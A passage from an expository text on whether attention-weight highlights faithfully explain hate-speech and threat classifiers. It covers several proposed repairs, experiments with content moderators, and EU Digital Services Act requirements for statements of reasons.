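The highlights became more plausible too. On business reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's heat map in 72.3% of cases.

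Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the texts. On short film reviews, the diversity LSTM did no better than the no-context model, so a developer could use the no-context model and avoid mixing entirely. On the drug tweets, the no-context model was more than six points worse, so the repair was useful there.

Hidden states that differ from one another can still contain information about other words. For example, the vector at "pay" could be very different from the one at "them" and yet contain information about "them". The output layer also works as before, so the most heavily weighted word can still count against the label.

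### Scaling each weight by its word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tackled the mixing by giving each word in the vocabulary a learned score of its own:

```
average   h_α = Σ_t α_t s_t h_t
score     s_t = sum of the elements of u_t e_t      (simplest version)
```

Here e_t is the word's embedding and u_t is a number learned for that word during training. The word "pay" gets the same score s_t regardless of the words around it. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which also give each word a single weight.

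They tested five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT, with two kinds of attention. One test deleted the top-ranked word from the text and counted how often the label changed. Another kept deleting words in order of rank until the label changed. The table gives averages without and with the simplest scaling. Higher figures are better in the first two columns, and lower figures are better in the last two.

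| Texts | Labels changed by top word (%), attention | Labels changed by top word (%), attention × gradient | Share of words deleted, attention | Share of words deleted, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tweets | 4.5 → 5.8 | 6.0 → 10.3 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.34 |
| Short film reviews | 16.7 → 12.5 | 24.1 → 29.4 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.23 |
| Long film reviews | 6.6 → 5.0 | 10.3 → 12.0 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
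| News articles | 3.5 → 3.1 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.31 |
| Anemia summaries | 3.0 → 2.5 | 4.3 → 6.2 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.02 |

The improvement is mostly in attention multiplied by its gradient. The plain weight got worse at identifying the top word in four of the five collections. The formula suggests that this is because the hidden state at "pay" is now multiplied by α_t s_t, so α_t alone describes its contribution less well than before. If "pay" has a weight of 0.50 and a score of 0.2, while "them" has 0.18 and 2.0, the multipliers are 0.10 and 0.36. An ordinary attention highlight would still shade "pay" darkest, even though "them" has the larger multiplier. The gradient with respect to α_t contains s_t, so the product of attention and gradient includes the score. A developer who adopts this repair therefore has to display that product instead of the plain weight.

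The classifiers performed about as well as before. With additive attention, the LSTM's F1 on the drug tweets rose from 0.73 to 0.75, while BERT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their scaled attention, multiplied by gradients, needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out, gradient × input or integrated gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those three methods to the unscaled classifiers, and the three methods usually needed fewer deletions too when applied to the scaled ones. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the scaled classifiers changing their labels more easily rather than from a better ranking of the words, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

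### Sparse weights

Softmax gives every position some weight, so a highlight can't be used to rule a word out. Sparse alternatives can give a position a weight of exactly zero. One of them, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights sum to 1. If the words in "we will make them pay" have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, the threshold is 1, so "pay" gets a weight of 1 and the other four words get 0.

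The display would be very clear, but the hidden state at "pay" would still contain information about the other words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They found only a weak relationship between each input word and the hidden state at its position, with or without sparse attention, and no convincing way to trace a few heavily weighted positions to a few influential words. They conclude that sparsity may even make attention less plausible as a tool for understanding the model. Leaving "them" completely white gives a reviewer more reason to think it played no part than shading it lightly would, but that conclusion may be just as wrong.

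Research on sparse attention has since moved to transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, describes training that penalises the number of active attention links while matching a dense model's performance, and reports that researchers have adapted it to already trained language models. In a small example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely. The sparse one attends to the two digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carry only when there is one.

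This doesn't refute Meister and colleagues. An engineer can recognise the correct procedure for addition in the pattern of links because it is already known, but there is no known procedure for recognising a threat to compare with a sparse pattern. Sparse links would make it easier to trace where information could have travelled in a moderation model, but a deletion test would still be needed to show which words mattered.

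### Training attention to match a target

Training can also act on the attention weights directly, with an extra term in the loss:

```
loss = ordinary loss + λ · (distance between attention weights and target weights)
```

In hate-speech work, the usual target for attention weights is a human rationale. If annotators marked only the last three words of a five-word post, "make", "them" and "pay", the target weight would be ⅓ for each of those words and 0 for the other two. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, the 2025 paper that found doubtful labels in HateXplain, takes this approach.

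If the training succeeds, the highlight becomes more plausible because the loss rewards agreement with people, but it doesn't necessarily become more faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe an experiment by Pruthi and others in which training penalised attention to words already known to matter for the task, and the models predicted about as well as before. Training can thus move the weights away from words that a classifier still uses, presumably because neighbouring hidden states also hold information about them. It could also move the weights onto the words that annotators marked while the classifier kept relying on something else.

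This would be most harmful where the classifier relies on a shortcut. Annotators have no reason to mark "Muslim" in an ordinary news sentence, so a classifier trained on their rationales would learn to give the word little attention. If the word still raised the hate score through other positions, the reviewer would lose the one sign that something was wrong. Supervision is safer in a model with little mixing, because reducing a word's attention weight also reduces its influence. Either way, a developer should report deletion scores before and after the training, since better agreement with the rationales doesn't show whether the model has changed which words it relies on.

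Human rationales also vary between people. Mihaila reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for the HateXplain annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two annotators of film reviews reached 0.84. A classifier trained on hate-speech rationales learns a compromise between people who often marked different words.

### Targets that need no annotators

The model's own response to deletion can replace the human target. Liu, in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, describes a method called AttCal that treats the attention weights as probabilities of deleting each word. It deletes a few words, measures the effect, and adjusts the attention layer so that deletions with a large effect become more likely:

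```
reward = distance between F(x) and F(x without the deleted words)
         − λ · (rise in classification loss, if any)
```

F is a small extra network that turns the text into a vector suited to the task. Attention trained this way should imitate the results of a deletion test, which brings it closer to faithfulness than training it to imitate annotators. It also has the weaknesses of that test. Liu acknowledges that the signal is weak when evidence is repeated in a text, as in a post with two threats. Because a distance is never negative, the resulting weights can't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

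The penalty in the second line is harder to justify. Removing a word that the correct label depends on will usually raise the classification loss, so the penalty discourages attention to some of the words that a faithful highlight should include. Liu includes the penalty to keep training stable, and its effect depends on λ.

Liu compared the three most heavily weighted words in each of 100 film-review sentences with the three that annotators chose. The average overlap was 0.68, on a scale where two shared words score 0.5 and three score 1. This tests plausibility, which is odd because the method targets the effect of deletion. Some of the accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. AttCal on RoBERTa-base classifies 92.1% of news articles correctly in one table and 84.8% in another. Liu claims a 15.8% gain for Llama3-8B, but the results show a rise from 75.2% to 84.0%.

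*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a small classifier so that its integrated gradients, rather than its attention weights, match word scores from a large language model. This has an advantage over supervising attention because integrated gradients depend on the classifier's output, so training can hardly change them without changing how the classifier responds to its input. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on group names also changed how their classifier responded.

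The paper also shows how faults in the scores used for training can carry over to the model. On a dataset of customer queries to a bank, LIME's top words overlapped heavily for similar classes, which were the ones an ordinarily trained model already confused most. Training on LIME's scores could therefore make the confusion worse. In one example, "set" and "alarm" mark a request to set an alarm, but a question about an existing alarm can contain the same words, and only "check" separates the two. Similarly, a threat and a report of a threat share most of their words, so scores that favour "kill" in both would do little to help a small classifier tell them apart. The paper's remedy is to give the language model the full list of labels before measuring how its answer changes when words are masked, and to combine the resulting scores with those of LIME and integrated gradients.

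### A better score from the same attention

A platform that can't retrain its classifier can still process the attention weights the classifier already computes. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to do this for BERT without changing BERT itself. For each token, ExpNet takes two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the opening marker to the token and one from the token to the marker. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into one score between 0 and 1, and the display highlights every token that scores above 0.5.

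ExpNet learns to imitate rationales. For the test on HateXplain, Mihaila trained it on film reviews and ungrammatical sentences in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had marked the important words. ExpNet therefore never trained on hate speech, although Mihaila did use HateXplain's human rationales to choose the language model and refine its instructions. ExpNet reached a token F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of the existing methods.

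Averaging the heads evidently discards useful information. A version of ExpNet given only the marker's 12 weights scored 0.484, while the plain average of those weights scored 0.362. A version given only the 12 weights in the other direction scored 0.503, higher than the full version.

Part of ExpNet's lead may come from being able to choose how many tokens to highlight, since the existing methods had to highlight nine in every post. When Mihaila compared how well the methods ranked all the tokens, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on HateXplain.

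Nothing in this training refers to what BERT does with the words. ExpNet takes only attention weights as input, so its highlight, like an ordinary attention highlight, wouldn't change if the output layer reversed the label. Mihaila also trained it only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. It can produce a highlight for a false alarm, but it learned what to highlight from words that people and Claude had marked as reasons for correct labels. A reviewer handling an appeal needs to know what went wrong, and ExpNet was not trained to show that.

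Eggen and colleagues bring the output back in by combining attention with gradients:

```
M    = average over layers and heads of [ A ∘ max(G, 0) ]
v(S) = Σ M(marker, i) for the words i in S
```

A contains a head's attention weights, G contains the gradient of the chosen label's logit with respect to each weight, and ∘ multiplies them entry by entry. The value v(S) stands in for the classifier's output given only the words in S, so Shapley values can divide the total among the words without running the classifier on each combination. In this version v is a plain sum, so each word's Shapley value equals its own entry in M, and the Shapley calculation adds nothing to the product of attention and positive gradient that did well in the deletion tests.

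This method relies on a linear approximation of the classifier, and Eggen and colleagues say that its scores are only as faithful to the model as that approximation is. The approximation can fail when words interact strongly. The method also sets negative gradients to zero, so within any one head, a word that counts against the label looks the same as a word with no effect.

Relevance propagation also starts from the output. It takes the logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same:

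```
logit = Σ relevance in the last layer = … = Σ relevance of the input words
```

It has no outside target to imitate, but a researcher has to choose the rules for dividing the total, and different rules can give different highlights with the same sum. In Mihaila's comparison on HateXplain, token F1 was 0.372 for the basic method, 0.391 for a version that also uses attention gradients, and 0.346 for a version that stops at the last transformer block. These figures again measure only agreement with annotators.

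### A model whose weights are the explanation

The threat detector by Nazarova and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties because it is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature of a tweet by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Each weight has a sign, and no layer mixes the features before they are weighted. The model is Bayesian, so it also gives a range for each weight. Among words, "listen" has the largest weight, 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.89. Nazarova and colleagues call a feature salient if its interval doesn't include zero.

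If each feature counts a word's occurrences, adding "listen" (weight 0.64) to a tweet multiplies the odds of a threat by e^0.64, or 1.90. Adding "kill" (weight 0.43) multiplies them by 1.54. A deletion test would be pointless, because the weight is the amount by which removing the word lowers the logit.

Nazarova and colleagues used 2,400 tweets, half of them threats, translated from Urdu into English. They tried two kinds of features: 80 single words, selected from 3,284, and 100 numbers from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context. The table gives the results on 240 test tweets.

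| Features | Accuracy | Threats found, of 120 | False alarms, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 80.83% | 89 | 15 |
| 100 ELMo numbers | 81.25% | 95 | 20 |

The version that uses words instead of ELMo features classifies one fewer of the 240 test tweets correctly. It misses six more threats and raises five fewer false alarms, a difference that might matter more to a platform than overall accuracy. With so few test tweets, sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the results don't show that either version is more accurate.

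The loss in performance compared with a transformer is probably larger. Nazarova and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned Urdu-BERT reached 87.5% on the original Urdu tweets. The gap of more than six points is only a rough guide, because the language differs and, as they acknowledge, translated tweets lack the slang of English-speaking users. They did not test a fine-tuned transformer on the English versions.

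A model that uses only 80 words also can't respond to any others. If neither "make" nor "pay" is on the list, the model scores "we will make them pay" the same as an empty post, because its preprocessing removes common words such as "we" and "them". The model can also rely on words that are poor evidence of a threat. "Khan" has a positive weight of 0.37, apparently largely because the tweets date from a political crisis in Pakistan and many concern Imran Khan. The weight faithfully shows that the model uses this shortcut, and a developer can see "Khan" in the list and remove it.

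Nazarova and colleagues compared their ranking with those of SHAP and AcME, a faster method that varies each feature across its values in the dataset.

| Rank | The model's own weights | SHAP | AcME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | listen | kill | khan |
| 2 | stop | khan | india |
| 3 | eyes | stop | lesson |

No word appears in all three lists, though Nazarova and colleagues call the explanations comparable. The lists can differ without any of them being wrong. In a linear model, a word's SHAP value is roughly its weight multiplied by the difference between its count in the tweet and its average count, so the overall ranking favours common words. If "listen" occurred in 2% of tweets and "kill" in 20%, their average SHAP values would be about 0.03 and 0.14, although "listen" has the larger weight. A word's weight measures its effect when it is present, and the SHAP ranking also reflects how often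 it occurs across the whole collection.

The ELMo version also has signed weights, but it is much harder to say what they refer to. Its largest weight is −10.07, on "feature 361". Nazarova and colleagues gave such features a meaning by feeding words to ELMo one at a time and naming each feature after the word that scored highest on it.

| Word | Weight as a word | Weight of the ELMo feature named after it |
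|---|---|---|
| khan | +0.37 | −10.07 |
| stop | +0.50 | −6.93 |
| listen | +0.64 | −6.79 |
| kill | +0.43 | +6.74 |

Three of the four weights change sign between the two versions. Both versions learned from the same tweets, so this would be unlikely if the features stood for the words. Each ELMo feature responds to many words, and each word affects many features, so deleting "khan" would change most of the 100 feature values. The weight of −10.07 is accurate for feature 361, but a reviewer can't delete that feature from a tweet. The ELMo estimates are also less certain. All of the top 20 words are salient, but only nine of the top 20 ELMo features are, and the feature named "kill" isn't one of them.

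Nazarova and colleagues say that their model doesn't support explanations of single tweets, and they use SHAP and AcME for the one they show. The model could easily support them with word features, since each word's contribution is its weight times its count. The tweet they chose warns that if anything happens to Imran Khan, "even your dogs will not be spared", which is the line a moderator would quote. The SHAP explanation shows a 57% probability of a threat. In it, "listen", the tweet's first word, pushes strongly towards that label, while "enemies" and "Imran" count against it.

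## What highlighted words do for people who review posts

A moderator who opens the tweet about Imran Khan needs to find the line about the dogs. Shading that line would help even if the classifier had relied mostly on "listen". On one view, highlights for moderators only have to be plausible, meaning that people find them convincing. The moderator reads the post and makes the decision, so badly placed shading wastes a few seconds at worst.

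The opposing view is that an unfaithful highlight, one that misreports what the classifier relied on, is harmful precisely when it is convincing. For example, if a woman posts that a man has written "we will make them pay" on her door, shading those five words makes the flag look justified and draws the moderator's attention away from the sentence in which she asks for help. If the display shaded "door" instead, the moderator would probably ignore the highlight.

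If the first view is right, misplaced highlights should barely change moderators' verdicts. If the second is right, verdicts should get worse on the posts the classifier got wrong.

### Faster decisions by professional moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran one of the few experiments with professional moderators. They asked 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 posts each. For 800 posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another 800, they also saw the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and for the remaining 800, they saw tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three settings varied between moderators.

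The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. That adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which usually take about four hours. Showing the policy rule made no measurable difference. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three had seen the tags in their first round, when they were still getting used to the posts.

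Calabrese and colleagues also planted errors. One post in ten broke no rule but had tags (or, in the second setting, a rule) suggesting that it did, and another one in ten was hateful but had a wrong explanation. Accuracy did not change significantly for either group, which supports the first view, because experienced moderators apparently kept to their own judgement when the tags were wrong. Only the harmless posts test this properly, since a moderator who believed the wrong explanation for a hateful post would still have reached the right verdict. But there were only 80 harmless posts in each setting, and a moderator who sees a false alarm once in ten posts may treat tags differently from one who sees false alarms all day.

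The time savings may not carry over to attention highlights at all. Human annotators produced the correct tags because the best available model had an F1 of only about 53%. The tags also named the role of each phrase, whereas with attention shading, the moderator would have to work out whether "immigrants" was the target or the insult. Even with tags this good, some moderators complained of inaccuracies and stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

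### When the model's advice is wrong

People with less experience seem easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and others in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. But they also cite evidence that non-professionals often change such judgements over time without any new information, so the explanations may not have caused all of the changes.

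*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on ordinary users who report illegal posts. In it, 450 people saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and were asked to choose the legal provision each illegal post broke. One group had no help. A second saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In the two assisted groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. Some of the wrong advice was close, such as the provision on incitement for a post that was hate speech, and some was legally irrelevant.

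When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes also tended to be legally closer to the right answer, especially when the wrong advice was a near miss or too broad. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct. But it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than the reasons written by people with no help.

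This is fairly good evidence for the second view, but Sekwenz and colleagues tested a suggestion and its rationale together. People who followed a wrong suggestion might have followed it without a rationale too. To find out what highlighting adds, an experimenter would have to show some moderators the label alone and others the same label with highlighted words.

*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) describes a comparison of that kind, though with images. Participants rated how correct a network's mistakes were with the help of an example image, and some also saw a box marking the feature that had influenced the network. In one case, the network had answered "lemon" for an image labeled "pot pie", and the box marked the pulp of a lemon. The paper reports that the box raised the average correctness rating from 2.83 to 3.04, but only for ambiguous images.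 The effect is small (p = 0.036, one-tailed), and the researchers separated out the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings.

The lemon example also complicates the second view, because the box made the mistake look more reasonable even though it may well have been faithful. Similarly, a faithful highlight on the woman's post might shade exactly the quoted words, and the moderator would still have to notice that they are a bad reason to flag it.

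The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues suggests showing reviewers evidence both for and against a flag. A threat classifier's display could mark words that raised the score in one colour and words that lowered it in another. This would require signed scores, which attention weights can't provide.

### ALERT and TRuST-M

Kamalakkannan Ravi, whose work on labelling articles by subreddit came up earlier, has also studied explanations for threat moderation. His first published study of threats on the messaging service Telegram was *Exploring Multi-Level Threats in Telegram Data with AI-Human Annotation* (Ravi, Vela and colleagues, 2023). For his doctorate at the University of Central Florida, completed in 2025, he then collected 2.3 million replies from 17 radical Telegram channels and built a system called ALERT to classify them as no threat, judicial threat or non-judicial threat. The last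 two labels presumably separate calls for punishment through the courts from calls for punishment outside them.

ALERT uses active learning, in which the model selects the posts most useful for people to label next. Ravi reports that this reduced labelling work by 86.5% and that a version of RoBERTa adapted to the domain scored above 90% on every classification measure. A later version of the model reached 95.8% accuracy. The system gives moderators several kinds of explanation.

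In TRuST-M (Threat Reasoning and User Study of Trust in Moderation), Ravi tested how explanations affect people's trust in moderation. The study was within-subjects, so the same participants experienced the different conditions and differences between people could not distort the comparison. Clearer explanations significantly increased trust, and participants who trusted the moderation more also tended to consider it more effective. The public summary omits the number of participants and whether the explanations included attention. The full text is due on 15 December 2026.

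These findings provide little evidence on whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts, of which 80 are threats and 20 are false alarms. A moderator who accepts every flag is right 80 times. A more sceptical moderator rejects ten of the false alarms but also four real threats, and is right 86 times. If a clearer explanation led the second moderator to accept every flag, trust would go up, but six more decisions would be wrong.

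The link between trust and perceived effectiveness does not show that highlighted words help reviewers, because both measures are opinions of the same participants. A convincing but false explanation could raise both. It would be a good sign if trust rose on posts the classifier labelled correctly and fell on the others. A study can only show this by scoring participants' decisions separately for the two groups of posts.

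Explanations can raise or lower trust without improving performance. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity who decided, with help from an AI system, whether to block suspicious internet domains. Those who received explanations reported lower trust and performed no better. Roch and colleagues suggest that the participants applied their own criteria and that seeing the system's decision boundaries made them doubt it. Blocking domains is a different job from judging posts, so this result does not contradict TRuST-M.

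Some researchers ask participants to predict a model's output instead of rating the model. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026), in *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, evaluated three explanation methods partly by simulatability (how well people can predict a classifier's output) and by what-if questions about changed inputs. Such a test would show that the highlight on "we will make them pay" is misleading. A moderator who saw "pay" shaded darkest would probably predict that deleting the word lowers the threat score, but in the worked example the score rises.

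### What EU law requires of a removal decision

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to send that user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the type of restriction, the ground for it (a law or the platform's own terms) and the facts behind it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging the decision.

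The article, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, refers to "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". It also requires the service to disclose any use of automated means, including whether software detected the content. If the service considers a post illegal, it must name the legal ground and explain why that ground applies.

A word highlight would not meet these requirements on its own. Shading the word "pay" doesn't identify a rule or explain how the post breaks it. It might help identify the passage in question, but a moderator can do that by quoting it. The German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in its 2025 complaint about Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, that the reasons must be specific enough for users to assess and use their legal remedies.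 This is one side's reading of the law, but if a regulator accepted it, a few shaded words would be even less adequate.

However, these provisions do not expressly require a word-by-word account of the classifier. When a moderator has read the post and decided, the relevant facts are those the moderator relied on. If software removes a post without human review, the "facts and circumstances relied on" might include what the classifier relied on, and an attention highlight would be a poor way to establish that.

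*Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how platforms' statements of reasons go into a public database run by the Commission. If platforms based these statements on unfaithful highlights, the errors would also reach anyone using the database to study moderation.

A separate European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), covers terrorist content. It lets a national authority order a platform to remove such content within one hour. The order form, in *Annex I* (2021), has tick boxes, each matching part of the legal definition. One box covers material that incites others to commit terrorist offences, for instance by glorifying terrorist acts. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *TCO Guide*, the platform must tell the user about the removal and, if the user asks, give the reasons.

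Highlighted words can't justify ticking that box either. Words like those highlighted in RADAR#'s ISIS example show a post's topic, but the authority has to decide whether the post glorifies an attack or reports it.

### Matching the test to the use

For triage, the classifier's score matters more than its highlight because the score decides which posts a moderator sees first. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that fully automated removal would either take down a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. On average, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive but not hateful. In a simulation, however, having people review the highest-ranked posts could prevent most engagement with hate at a cost below the maximum regulatory fines. A plausible highlight may be good enough for this work if the moderator still reads the whole post.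 A platform should check this by comparing its own moderators' speed and accuracy with and without highlights, especially on false alarms, which would be far more common in such a queue than in the Snapchat experiment.

The shading should also cover all the relevant passages. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) warns that a minimal highlight shows only part of why a comment is objectionable, which makes a fair overall decision harder. It adds a second layer that searches the unselected words for evidence the first selection missed. In "we will make them pay, we will burn it down", this layer should add the second threat to the highlight, which a moderator may need to see before choosing between a warning and a suspension.

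A moderator who justifies a removal should write about the post and the rule, which doesn't require highlighted words. The post's author can dispute a reason such as "The post threatens to burn down a building." If the moderator instead writes "The system flagged the word 'pay'," that is a claim about the classifier, and the platform would need to run at least a deletion test on that post before making it. A good average score for the highlighting method is not enough, because the method may have failed on that post.

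Plausibility can be a disadvantage in an audit for bias. An auditor looks for words that should not affect the threat score, such as the names of religious groups, and a display trained to imitate human annotators will tend to leave them unhighlighted. The auditor needs faithful, signed word scores and should confirm them by changing the input. If replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in otherwise identical posts regularly lowers the threat score, the classifier treats the two groups differently, whatever the highlighting shows. The auditor should also compare false-alarm rates between groups on real posts, because edited sentences may not resemble what people write.

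Research claims about language need the most support. Ravi presents RICo, the Reddit dataset, as a way to study how language shifts from mainstream to radicalised worldviews. Suppose a researcher finds that "border" has a large attention weight in articles labelled "restricted" and concludes that radicalised writers favour the word. The researcher would first have to show that the word raises the score for that label, and the finding should then hold in models trained with other random seeds and on text from other sites. Even then, because the label comes from the subreddit, the result would describe what the restricted communities shared, not how radicalised people write. To show only that one group uses "border" more often than another, it is simpler to count the word in both sets of texts, which requires no classifier.
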